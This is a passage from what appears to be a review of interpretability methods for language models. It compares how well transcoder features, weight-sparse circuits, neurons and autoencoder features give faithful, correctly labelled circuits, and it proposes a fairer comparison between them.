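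One influential transcoder feature seemed to do the same. It activated most strongly in lists of dates, just before the later years, including in one list written in Roman numerals. But its output vectors favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in year 90, so "promotes large years" describes its direct effect better than "greater than". Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30. Several such features could together make the comparison even if none does so alone. Goodfire read these effects from the output vectors, so an ablation might also show effects that pass through later layers.

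Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with labels of the form "say X". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so a larger dictionary can reproduce the model better but make a broad label less accurate. Supernodes partly solve this, but a supernode for one prompt may miss the features that play the same role on another.

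Their addition example shows how a label can be partly right, correctly implying which digit of the answer will change but not what it will change to. On "36+59=", suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the first result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

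### Training a network with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* needs no substitute because it makes the network itself simpler. During training, the OpenAI researchers repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or one channel through which a layer reads, writes or attends.

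The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by this test.

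The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
4. The copied signal raises the matching closing mark.

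This circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network. Some, but not all, of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the training data.

These circuit sizes and losses concern scores. The best evidence about labels comes from a different task, in which the model must close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers concluded that one attention head averages a "bracket detector" over all the text so far, and that a later head treats a high average as a nested list. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model use too many. Both changes caused the predicted errors, and the researchers confirmed that the first also fooled the unpruned model. The errors also tracked the strength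 of the signal that supposedly held the average. A list of the circuit's important nodes would not have predicted these results.

The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. They say their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Swapping values that a label treats as equivalent left performance unchanged on some tasks but not in general. They replaced the values of nodes outside the circuit with averages, and found in early tests that using values from random text instead set a much harder standard.

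### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that would answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, where the sentence called for "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The normal pronoun task took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The search can therefore assemble a small circuit for a task the model was never trained to do.

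Labels based on the pruned model could also be wrong for the original model. In one circuit, a node's value at the last token depended on whether the first person named was male or female, and the node suppressed "him" accordingly. In the original model, its value there did not depend on that person. Another node marked male names in the original model but female names after pruning.

Some circuits also failed on new sentences. Drori used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", and searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names differed in gender. A circuit can solve these by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these found circuits that used the second rule, which is wrong. Those circuits almost always failed when both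 names had the same gender, while the model itself gave the right answer an average probability of 81%.

Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also replaced nodes with zeros rather than averages because this gave smaller circuits, though he acknowledges that averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't refute the OpenAI circuits, which passed some tests in the complete model. But they show that a small circuit with readable nodes and a low loss can still have the wrong labels.

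Even if the labels are right, they describe specially trained models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. To explain an existing dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse one alongside it and used linear maps, called bridges, to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on punctuation had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging, but the sparse model is again a substitute, so researchers still need to check whether its steps match the dense model's.

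### Using the neurons already there

Arora and colleagues found the nearly perfect circuits of about 200 neurons described earlier without using a substitute or a new model. They also compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in the same model, on the same sentences. With an averaged-gradient method like that of Marks and colleagues, feature circuits were somewhat smaller than neuron circuits with the same score, but with RelP, neurons did about as well as features.

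If anything, the comparison favoured the features, because a feature circuit could include an autoencoder's error term, which may hold far more information than one neuron. The result is strong evidence that a small, high-scoring circuit does not require learned features. But such a circuit isn't necessarily easy to read. When Arora and colleagues selected edges as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

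Arora and colleagues labeled each neuron with an existing description. A language model had written 20 candidates per neuron, and its developers had kept the one that best predicted when the neuron was active. On the question about Dallas, Arora's team found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups much like the supernodes in Claude's graph.

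Changing the strength of any group of neurons except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. But the researchers selected the neurons partly for their descriptions and chose a strength for each group separately. A comparison with matched random neurons would help show how much of the effect depends on the labels, since intervening on random features in Gemma-2 2B often removed the original answer too.

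Arora and colleagues' test of the same neuron across 50 questions about state capitals is more convincing. The neuron's description was 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', and they varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value. In most cases, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which is consistent with the neuron helping the model get from a state to its capital.

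### A comparison on equal terms

Most direct comparisons between units concern scores. Each study also tests some labels, but usually for only one of the units it compares.

| Units compared | Same model? | Result on scores | Did both sides' labels face the same interventions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders | Yes | Cross-layer graphs are shorter and more complete | No |
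| Nodes in sparse and dense models | No | Sparse circuits are about 16 times smaller | No |
| Neurons and autoencoder features | Yes | About equal with RelP | No |

Ameisen and colleagues compared automated interpretability ratings and found that cross-layer features scored higher than per-layer ones. Both scored higher than neurons, but only after the researchers had set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the fairer baseline would leave the neurons unchanged and trace them with the same method. These ratings also don't measure the effect of intervening on a feature.

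In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) offer a partial model for a fairer test. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on image generators, using the same architecture and training procedure so that only the input differed. With the same number of active features, the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs at least as well as the autoencoders did. In separate experiments, annotators judged images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Interventions on features chosen from a transcoder graph damaged the pictured object less often than interventions on the same number of features chosen because they were active together. Mazur and colleagues did not test whether labels on transcoder features predict the effects of interventions better than labels on autoencoder features.

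To settle that question for language models, researchers would need to test cross-layer features, per-layer features, autoencoder features and plain neurons from one model, using the same prompts and tracing method. The same people or program would label each set, with equal time and without seeing any intervention results. Each label would have to name the tokens that an intervention should make more or less likely. The researchers would then intervene in the original model and compare each set with its own matched random controls.

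A fair comparison would have to match the size of the change to the model's activations as well as the number of nodes, because one cross-layer feature can write to many layers. It would also have to let later layers respond freely. Otherwise, a transcoder that skips a step in the model's computation could pass the test. Weight-sparse models could be included only through a bridge to a dense model or alongside a dense model trained on the same data.

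The choice of units would explain part of the mismatch if labels on one kind of unit predicted both the expected and the unexpected changes more often than labels on other kinds, on new prompts and with interventions of equal strength. If the labels' predictions failed about equally often for every kind of unit, despite the units' different faithfulness scores, better units alone would not fix the mismatch.
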